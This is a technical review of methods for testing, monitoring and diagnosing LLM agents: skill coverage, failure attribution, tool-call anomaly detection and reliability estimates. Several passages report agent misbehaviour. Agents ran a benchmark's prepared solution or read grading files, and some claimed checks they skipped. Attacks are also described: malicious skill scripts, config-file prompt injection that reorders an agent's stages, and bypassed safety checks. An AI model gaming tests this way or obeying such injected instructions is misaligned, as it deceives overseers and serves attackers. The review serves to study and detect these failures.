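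To compare runs a and b, AgentSpy calculates each resource's share of use within its type. With $a_r$ and $b_r$ for resource r's share in the two runs, the similarity for one type is

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_r\min(a_r,b_r)}{\sum_r\max(a_r,b_r)}$$

If one run makes five-sixths of its connections to Crossref and one-sixth to another server, and a second run splits its connections equally between the two, their similarity is (1/2 + 1/6)/(5/6 + 1/2) = 0.5. AgentSpy averages the similarity scores for commands, files and servers.

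Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times on each of 77 tasks. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of runs of the same task were more similar than sets that included another task. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task whose instructions differed most. The result shows that the star graph captures what a task involves, but not that it can detect a subtle change in how an agent carries out the task.

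AgentSpy also measures *skill coverage*. Many agents come with *skills*, which are folders of instructions, reference documents and scripts for a type of work, and skill coverage is the share of a skill's files that the agent reads, writes or runs. In one task, an agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography, using a skill with 14 files. Its three runs covered one, one and two of the files, and all three passed every test. The extra file in the third run was a search script that failed because it needed missing software, so it raised coverage without helping the agent.

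Low skill coverage can show that a successful run is poor evidence about the skill, though it need not be a fault, since a task may need only part of a skill. Two of the researchers reviewed 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed. They judged that the agent had reached its answer without the skill's guidance in 15 of them. In two of those 15, it had run the benchmark's prepared solution instead of working out the answer. They also found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88, including six in which the agent read the files used to grade it. The researchers made these judgments by reading AgentSpy's reports, so the result supports using the reports to aid human review rather than using the scores as automatic alarms.

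*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) counts instructions instead of files. A model extracts rules from a skill, such as using Excel formulas when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet, and people check and correct the list. A run covers this rule if it adds calculated values. It passes if it uses formulas to do so and fails otherwise. This separates coverage from correctness, unlike FLARE's list of misbehaviours.

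On SkillsBench, which Bühler and colleagues also used, five combinations of agent and model covered between 38.7% and 45.5% of the rules on average, leaving more than half of the written guidance untested. The differences between the five are harder to interpret, because a language model decided which rules each run covered, and it agreed with human judgments 88.6% of the time.

Monitoring system calls can also miss attacks. Bühler and colleagues gave an agent skills that told it to run malicious scripts, and used AgentSpy to check its system calls against rules such as never reading private keys. AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18 attacks the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. In the four attacks it missed, the script had added a malicious destination to a code repository's settings but had not yet sent anything there, so the system calls showed only an ordinary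 change to a file the agent was allowed to edit.

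## Can traces show that an agent's run is abnormal and where it went wrong?

When an agent fails a task, its developer usually has a log and wants to know which step to fix. For ordinary programs, a statistical method called *spectrum-based fault localisation* helps with this and takes little computation. It records which parts of a program each test runs and ranks them by how much more often they appear in failing runs than in passing ones. Yoo and colleagues suggest applying it to clusters of an agent's steps. If a cluster appears often in failing runs but rarely in normal ones, the prompt behind those steps may need work.

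### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

One common ranking formula is Ochiai. If F runs fail, and an action a appears in $f_a$ of them and in $p_a$ passing runs, its score is

$$\text{Ochiai}(a)=\frac{f_a}{\sqrt{F\,(f_a+p_a)}}$$

Suppose a developer runs a research agent ten times on the same question and six runs fail.

| Action | Failing runs (of 6) | Passing runs (of 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
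| Search with a vague query | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Write a plan | 6 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Search for the exact title | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |

The vague search correctly ranks first, but the plan ranks close behind, even though it appears in every run and so cannot explain why some runs failed.

The method doesn't work if all ten runs fail, because the ranking then shows only which actions are common. The formula reduces to the square root of the share of runs that contain the action. The plan, which appears in all ten, would score 1, and a vague search in nine of them would score 0.95. Runs are most likely to all fail on hard tasks, where the developer most needs help.

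### Rerunning a failed task

Ge, Xie and colleagues adapted the method to systems of several agents. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, describe a tool called FAMAS, which works as follows:

1. Run the failed task 20 more times and mark each run as a success or a failure.
2. Split the logs into chunks and have a language model turn each entry into a triple of agent, action and resulting state.
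3. Group the triples by agent, then have the model merge those that mean the same thing.
4. Score every triple in the original failed run and blame the one with the highest score.

In one example, a system has to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. It searches with a poor description at steps 3 and 21. A language model given the log attributed the failure to a later step containing the words "file not found", which looked more like an error. Comparing runs can avoid this mistake, because failing runs share the poor search while successful runs usually use a different one.

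FAMAS replaces Ochiai with a longer formula:

$$S=(1+\log_{1/\lambda} n)\,K\,(1+\beta)(1+\gamma)$$

K is a standard fault-localisation score, adjusted to discount repetition within a run. The term β is the action's share of everything its agent did, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that include the action. Both terms keep an agent that rarely acts from dropping out of the ranking. The count n is the number of times the action occurs in the original failed run, and λ is 0.9 by default.

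As printed, the formula strongly favours actions that the failed run repeated. Its first factor is 1 for an action that occurs once and about 7.6 for one that occurs twice, while the other factors together cannot exceed 4. This weighting suits the fish-bag case, but it could also favour a harmless routine step.

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. The 126 short runs average about 9 steps, and the 58 long runs average about 50.

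| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o reading the log (best version for each column) | 54.6% | 19.7% |
| Ochiai | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.35% |

The added terms helped mainly on long runs. Of the 58 long runs, K alone found the right action in 14 and FAMAS found it in 24. Of the 126 short runs, K found it in 25 and FAMAS in 30. This fits the heavy weight on repetition, since an agent has more time to repeat a mistake in a long run.

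The comparison with GPT-4o favours FAMAS in one respect, because FAMAS identifies a triple, which can occur at several steps, while GPT-4o had to identify a single step. FAMAS also needs someone to judge whether each rerun succeeded, and it takes 105 minutes per failure on average. A developer could save much of that time by using five reruns instead of 20, which still gave 46 correct actions on average, compared with 54.

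A version using another formula, Tarantula, got only 2.2% of actions right. Ge and colleagues attribute this to tasks on which no run succeeded. Ties may also have contributed. Tarantula gives the top score to every action that appears only in failing runs, even if in just one, and the researchers counted a tie as a miss.

### How often can a method name the step?

Most newer methods have a language model analyze a single failed run. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, in which a judge model first proposes which agent caused the failure and at which step. Three evaluators with different prompts then examine the log and vote, and each vote is weighted by the evaluator's stated confidence. The method fine-tunes the judge on these discussions and uses the improved judge for new failures.

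The table compares AgentLocate with two other recent results. None of these methods saw the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Failed runs | Correct agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLocate with a 7-billion-parameter model | Who&When, short | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| AgentLocate with the same model | Who&When, long | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Adaptive influence graphs with Opus-5 | Who&When, short | 71.2% | 55.2% |
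| Adaptive influence graphs with Opus-5 | Who&When, long | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| An agent that reads full logs and reruns steps | TraceElephant | 60.6% | 27.6% |

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the 55.2% as a new record for short runs. The same model reached 42.4% on short runs and 25.9% on long ones when asked to check the log step by step. The graph helped considerably on short runs, but on long runs it added only two correct cases out of 58. A developer can now expect to identify the right agent about two-thirds of the time, but the exact step only about half the time in short runs and less than a third of the time in long ones.

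AgentLocate's scores are less certain because Xia and colleagues held back only part of the benchmark for testing. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 short runs and 24 long ones, so one long run would change the long-run score by about four points. When the judge instead read the log one step at a time, the same model found the exact step in 37.5% of long runs, compared with 16.7% before.

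Near misses can still be useful, since a developer can read the surrounding steps. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step prompting found the exact step in 22–27% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in 59–61%. However, allowing three steps on either side gives a seven-step window, which covers most of a typical short run.

A method can also score well by learning where mistakes usually occur. If 40% of the labelled mistakes were at the first step, always answering "step 1" would be right 40% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies position as the main confound in this task, so it reports how much a method improves on guessing from position alone.

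### What counts as the decisive mistake?

The labels for where a run went wrong are open to dispute. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that is supposed to catch such errors misses it. Xia and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, so they would blame the invented fact. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until it missed the error. A method's answer could therefore be correct under only one of these definitions.

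Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that records what each agent received as well as what it produced. They judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone. On TraceElephant, removing the inputs and the description of the system reduced how often one method found the exact step at fault from 30% to 17%, even though the method also saw the correct answer. Before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement score was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the methods' apparent errors may therefore be cases where the fault is ambiguous.

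Another benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this ambiguity by creating the mistakes. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already diagnose nearly all of them correctly. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, which have to seem reasonable to the agent at the time.

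### Learning the normal order of tool calls

All these methods start from a run already known to have failed. To find suspicious runs among thousands of others, a company needs a description of normal behaviour. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns such a description from harmless runs, much as Daikon learns likely invariants from ordinary programs. It uses only the tool calls, their results and their order.

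One of TraceAegis's test agents helps patients find the right clinic. The agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, and then consults one or more departments. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might be sent to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. TraceAegis puts tools that can be called in either order on the same level of a hierarchy and splits the run into two shorter paths, one for each department. It therefore treats both orders as normal, even if it hasn't seen that pair of departments before.

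A language model then summarises the conditions under which each path occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new run raises an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar path, such as consulting a department before looking up the symptoms, or if it follows a familiar path under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

Liu and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of abnormal runs caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best score was 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for an agent that submits purchasing requests. (The paper's introduction appears to swap the two.) When the same language models judged the runs without TraceAegis, they scored 0.850 and 0.648. Removing the hierarchy, which splits the paths, lowered the best clinic score to 0.756, while removing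 the conditions lowered it only to 0.908, so the hierarchy contributes more.

These scores may not hold in ordinary use, where abnormal runs are rare. The published figures for the clinic agent imply a test with about 300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs, in which TraceAegis caught 289 abnormal runs and raised about 10 false alarms. If only 100 of 10,000 runs were abnormal, TraceAegis would catch 96 of them at the same rates and raise about 330 false alarms, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong.

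In a test at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 deliberately altered paths in an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. The agent normally follows five fixed stages, so such a change is easy to recognise. An agent like AutoFL chooses its own next step, so a detector has a much less regular order to learn from.

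### Faults that a trace does not reveal

An agent can also fail because a tool or connection breaks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark made by injecting ten kinds of fault into five multi-agent systems. Each system ran on five inputs, once with each fault and once without any, which produced 275 traces. Five language models then had to identify the fault and its location from a single trace.

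The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right type of fault first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It found the faulty component in 31% of the runs where one existed, and got both the type and the component right in 22%. The researchers tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so other models may score higher. For each fault, the table gives the number of runs, out of 25, in which a model's first three guesses included the right fault.

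| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Message to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Another agent responds late | 13 | 7 |
| Tool's output is altered | 5 | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Agent repeats the same call | 6 | 2 |
| Safety check is bypassed | 1 | 1 |
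| Oversized output fills the model's context | 1 | 0 |

The models found faults that left an explicit error message and missed most of the others. Their failure on repeated calls is the most surprising, because every affected trace contains at least three identical calls and the summary given to the models includes the count. A simple rule that counts identical calls would find all 25 affected traces, though it might also flag harmless retries. Zhang and colleagues leave such rule-based detectors to future work.

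Other faults are hard to recognise without knowing what should have happened. When the researchers also supplied a normal run on the same input, Qwen3-14B detected oversized outputs 55 percentage points more often and slow tools 35 points more often. The normal run did not help with bypassed safety checks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the genuine check also passes a harmless input, so a forged pass looks the same. Some of these cases may therefore be impossible to solve from the trace, and a low score on them is weak evidence about the model's ability. To detect a bypass, a developer would need to run the safety check again or keep a separate record of its decision.

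### Predicting the outcome from the shape of a run

A run's overall shape might indicate whether it will succeed, even if no single step looks wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a *graph neural network*, which takes a graph as input, on the graphs they had built from ten AutoFL runs per bug. The network predicted whether AutoFL's final answer was correct, and more than 80% of the answers it predicted to be correct were correct (a precision above 0.8). Yoo and colleagues suggest making such predictions from unfinished runs, so that a developer could save money by stopping runs that seem likely to fail. This is harder because the mistake may not have happened yet.

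In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to catch a bad step before the agent takes it. They build a graph from past runs, with actions as nodes and the observations between them as edges. A graph neural network then checks each proposed action for problems such as repetition or an unmet precondition, and the agent reconsiders any action that triggers a warning. On four sets of planning and simulated household or science tasks, the warnings raised the share of tasks agents passed by 14.69% on average.

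The graph detector was the most accurate method in 10 of 12 comparisons, with accuracies of 62% to 93%. But it typically beat the better of two ordinary text classifiers by only about three percentage points, and on one planning task a word-count classifier did slightly better. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the wording of the steps rather than the shape of the graph. This agrees with Gill and colleagues' earlier finding that adding transitions to a list of visited clusters hardly improved predictions.

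*TraceGraph* maps the regions where runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail, and calls the bad regions traps. It presents the maps as descriptions, not blind predictors of success, because the outcomes of the runs determine which regions count as traps. For example, its formula gives a region an initial score of 0.25 if the only run to visit it failed and 0.75 if that run succeeded, so using the map to predict the same run's result would be circular.

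A fairer test is whether traps found in earlier runs help with new ones. The researchers watched three models that had not contributed to the map as they fixed software bugs, and intervened when a run entered a state resembling a known trap. The agents solved 40.4% of the tasks when they continued normally from there, and 43.5% when the researchers made the model's choices more random. They solved 42.9% when a note told them to re-examine the evidence, but chance could explain that gain. Every comparison began at a suspected trap, so the experiment doesn't show that intervening at traps works better than intervening at other times.

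### Common mistakes, rare successes and missing evidence

An action can be common in failing runs because failure causes it. Suppose the research agent apologises for finding nothing in all six failing runs and in none of the passing ones. The apology has an Ochiai score of 1, so it outranks the vague search that caused the failures. Language models used as judges can make a similar mistake. Xia and colleagues found that they often wrongly attributed failures to agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier errors first become visible. But those agents were also among the most common true sources of failure, so the judges' choices may partly reflect how often those agents are at fault.

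Rare behaviour is just as ambiguous. If the clinic adds a new department, TraceAegis will flag the first correct referral to it as abnormal. Annotators examined 50 of *TraceGraph*'s trap regions and classed 36% as exploration, which a hard problem may require. A developer who used such alarms to stop runs automatically could discard the most original solutions.

A log may also leave out the event that caused the failure. It usually records what an agent wrote and which tools it called, but an agent can report that it checked a result when it didn't, and a script can do things that show up only in its system calls. Detectors that use the model's activations might add evidence, but they too flag unusual behavior, which may not be the cause of the failure.

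The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change that step and run the rest again. Chen and colleagues' method did this and raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when it also knew the correct answer. The small gain may partly reflect how unpredictable agents are. In the ten-run example, the agent succeeds 40% of the time without any correction, so one successful rerun after fixing the search is weak evidence that the search caused the failure. The developer would have to repeat the run several times from the same point, with and without the change, and compare the success rates.

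## What do these measurements say about how reliable a system is?

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure under stated conditions of use. Coverage scores count units such as neurons, clusters of an agent's steps or the instructions in a skill. They don't measure how often real use will involve each unit or whether the system will then behave correctly, so they aren't probabilities of success.

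Suppose tests have covered every tool of the shop's customer-service agent, and the agent fails on 0.1% of order look-ups and 5% of refund requests. If one request in ten is for a refund and the rest are look-ups, it fails 0.59% of the time. If nine in ten are for refunds, it fails 4.5% of the time, although tool coverage is still 100%.

### Weighting by use

The missing information is an *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. If $w_i$ is the share of inputs of kind i and $f_i$ is the failure rate on them, then

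$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined an operational profile with evidence of a classifier's robustness to produce a measure much like the probability of failure per use. They knew of only two earlier papers that tested neural networks in an operational context to assess them.

Untested kinds of input still count toward a system's overall reliability, but their failure rate is unknown. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) similarly separates situations with enough data from those without. If tests represent 80% of real use and the system is right 99% of the time on that 80%, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 79.2% to 99.2%, depending on the other 20%. So even a coverage score weighted by real use sets only loose limits on reliability.

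Tests chosen to expose faults give a misleading failure rate unless the tester corrects for how they were chosen. Zhao and colleagues cite a method by Guerriero et al. that looks for misclassified inputs while keeping the estimate unbiased. In a simple version of this approach, suppose a classifier is unsure about 10% of the images it receives. A tester labels 500 of those and 500 others, and finds 100 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The raw error rate is 10.5%, but weighting each group by its share of the images received gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

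### A thousand runs without a failure

Now suppose a tester draws n requests at random from real use, checks every result and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

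The *rule of three* puts the failure rate below about 0.3% after a thousand runs without a failure. One failure in the thousand would raise that limit to about 0.47%. The formula doesn't include coverage.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large number of runs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of a client who wants the chance that a test input exposes a vulnerability to be at most one in 100 million. By the rule of three, that takes 300 million runs without a failure. A fuzzer can do that many runs on a fast program, but an agent that takes a minute per run would need about 570 years on one machine.

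The runs must also be independent. Suppose a tester picks ten tasks at random and runs an agent a hundred times on each. An agent that always fails on one task in ten would have a 35% chance of passing all thousand runs, because that is the chance that none of the ten tasks is one it fails on. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. Rerunning the same tests after fixing the failures they exposed causes a similar problem, since the developer has fitted the system to those tests.

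Finally, the limit on the failure rate depends on recognising failures when they happen. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) describes the difficulty of knowing the correct result, called the *test oracle problem*, as the main challenge in testing AI. If a checker misses half of all failures at random, the limit after a thousand apparently perfect runs doubles to 0.6%. If it always misses one kind of failure, such as an agent claiming to have made a check that it skipped, the runs set no limit on how often that kind happens.

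### The chance of meeting something new

Fuzzing researchers have borrowed another estimate from ecology, which doesn't require a judgment of whether each result is correct. Böhme treats a test input as an animal caught in a survey and a behaviour, such as a path through the program, as its species. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

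where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in n runs. Suppose a tester assigns each of 1,000 runs to one behaviour cluster, and 20 clusters contain a single run. The next run then has about a 2% chance of entering a new cluster.

This is because 20 of the thousand runs are each the only run in their cluster, so each one's cluster would be new to the other 999 runs. If the next run comes from the same source, it should have about a 2% chance of entering a new cluster.

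An agent's run often passes through several clusters, and Böhme describes a separate model for this case. The same fraction then estimates the average number of new clusters per run, and the chance of meeting at least one may be lower. If all 20 rare clusters came from five runs, the tester would have seen something new in only those five, so the chance would be about 0.5%.

The estimate can be far off when there are few runs. After the shop agent's first five runs it would have been zero, yet the sixth run took a new path. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee for n independent samples. With a confidence of 95%, the error is at most

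$$\frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{n}}$$

For a thousand runs, the margin is about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee only rules out a chance above 18%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 260,000 runs. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the estimate is usually closer to the true value than the margin suggests. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), the estimate closely followed the true value on two artificial distributions with 100 categories each.

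Coverage-guided fuzzers violate the assumption that inputs are independent, because they build new inputs from earlier ones that led to a discovery. Böhme tested the estimate anyway, on six security-critical programs fuzzed for a total of 8.2 months, and found that its bias was reasonably low and shrank as the number of inputs grew. But the estimate is for the chance that the *fuzzer* will find something new, which may be very different from the chance that a user will.

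### New behaviour and failure

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has exposed an error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will, because the first error would itself be a new behaviour. This works for crashes, which a fuzzer can easily separate from normal runs.

It doesn't work for clusters of activations or agent steps, because a wrong answer can come from a familiar cluster, as the runtime monitors for digit classifiers showed. A 2% chance of new behaviour therefore doesn't limit the failure rate among the other 98% of runs. A tester could count failures as a separate behaviour, but would then need a reliable checker again. With such a checker and no failures in a thousand independent runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate without any need to count behaviours.

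The estimate is more useful for planning human review. If people have examined an example from every known cluster, they can use the estimate to predict how often future runs will fall outside those clusters.

The estimated chance that the next run will fall in a new cluster depends on how the tester draws the clusters. It is zero if every run goes in one cluster and 100% if every run gets its own. In the *DeepGauge* experiments, 5,000 images produced 4,999 top-1 patterns on ResNet-50. Of these patterns, 4,998 appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next image would produce a new one is 4,998/5,000, or 99.96%. This estimate is probably accurate, but it is not a reason to distrust the network.

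Changes in use or in the model are harder to deal with. If a tenth of next month's requests are in a language that no earlier user wrote in, the chance of new behaviour could rise from 2% to nearly 12%. A new version of the model may behave differently on every request, so runs of the old version can't be treated as a sample of the new one's behaviour. The same is true if a developer rewrites the agent's prompt or a tool starts returning different results. The rule of three has this limitation too. A team that updates its agent every week may never collect enough runs of one version to support a strong claim about its reliability.

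### Has anyone applied it to networks or agents?

No study appears to have applied the Good–Turing estimate to the execution traces of neural networks or LLM agents. *AgentAssay* comes closest, but the formula it borrows from ecology estimates the number of unseen paths rather than the chance that a run takes one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies the estimate to arbitrary facts in training data.

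Pal and colleagues apply the idea to the situations a classifier will face. Their *blind-spot mass* is the probability that an input belongs to a state with fewer than τ examples in the data. In one experiment, the states were activities, such as walking, recorded by wearable sensors. Splitting the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity increased the number of observed states from 14 to 78 and also increased the blind-spot mass. With still finer states, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

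They found roughly the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and concluded that the method works across fields. The agreement is weak evidence, because with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses, most codes will have only a few examples. The sensor recordings were also not independent, since each five-second window in the public dataset overlapped the next by half.

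A more basic problem is that Pal and colleagues calculated their results from observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate. A state that never appeared has an observed frequency of zero, so this calculation can't show how much of real use is missing from the data.

### What the testing standards list

The ISO/IEC guidelines of 2020 include a chapter on looking inside neural networks during testing. It lists six measures: neuron, threshold, sign-change, value-change, sign-sign and layer coverage. A separate clause discusses their effectiveness. The document is a technical report, which offers information rather than requirements, and ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025. The list predates most of the correlation studies and coverage for language models and agents.

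ISO/IEC's newer *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025) does include requirements. Under it, testers start from the risks of a particular system and choose techniques to match. The final draft has separate clauses on common and specialist coverage measures, with about two pages on the specialist ones. Other parts of the series deal with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and with systems that answer text prompts.

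Starting from risks is sensible because neuron coverage predicts faults poorly. A standard can give testers common names for coverage measures, but they still need evidence about the system's use and failures to support a reliability claim based on a coverage score.

### Aviation turns to operating conditions

Aviation has required structural coverage of critical code for decades, but not to estimate reliability. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains the purpose of coverage in DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B. Developers write tests from the software's requirements and then check which code those tests reach. Unreached code may do something nobody asked for, or may show that a requirement or test is missing.

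Structural coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, since a single input can run all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, conclude that it loses its ability to distinguish between tests. Developers also can't trace a single weight to a particular requirement, the way they can trace a line of code.

One way around this is to use networks only where failure would be minor. DO-178C has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can already meet every requirement at level D, which does not require structural coverage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

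The European agency, EASA, began with general guidance and will not initially accept machine learning in components at the two most critical levels. EASA (2026) asks for evidence, in place of code coverage, that a system performs safely within a declared *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Regulators should ask whether that evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

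Most of the new documents are unfinished. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper, which EASA says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. Comments on the draft closed in August.

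The joint industry standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December. The 2025 draft covered only networks that stop learning before use, and only up to level C.

For the most critical software, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structured argument that the system has the right purpose, carries it out correctly and does no unacceptable harm. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy.

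Coverage of operating conditions has a clearer denominator than neuron coverage because engineers can name the conditions being counted. For example, five distances from the runway, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations. But if tests cover 59 of them, the missing one could account for 0.1% of real landings or 30%. To estimate reliability, engineers need the share of landings in each combination (the operational profile) and the failure rate for each. They may also have left a condition that matters, such as a dirty camera lens, off the list.

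Monitoring for out-of-distribution inputs can then help keep the system within the conditions that the tests represent. Suppose a network fails on 0.3% of landings inside its domain, and 1% of landings fall outside it. If a monitor hands 90% of those outside landings to a pilot, the network still handles 0.1% of all landings in untested conditions. Even if it failed on all of these, its overall failure rate would be about 0.4%, not counting unnecessary handovers. Without the monitor, the rate could be as high as 1.3%. The 0.4% figure assumes that the monitor catches 90% of outside landings in the conditions that actually arise, but a monitor's performance on one kind of unfamiliar input is a poor guide to its performance on another, as with the X-rays that OBSan missed.
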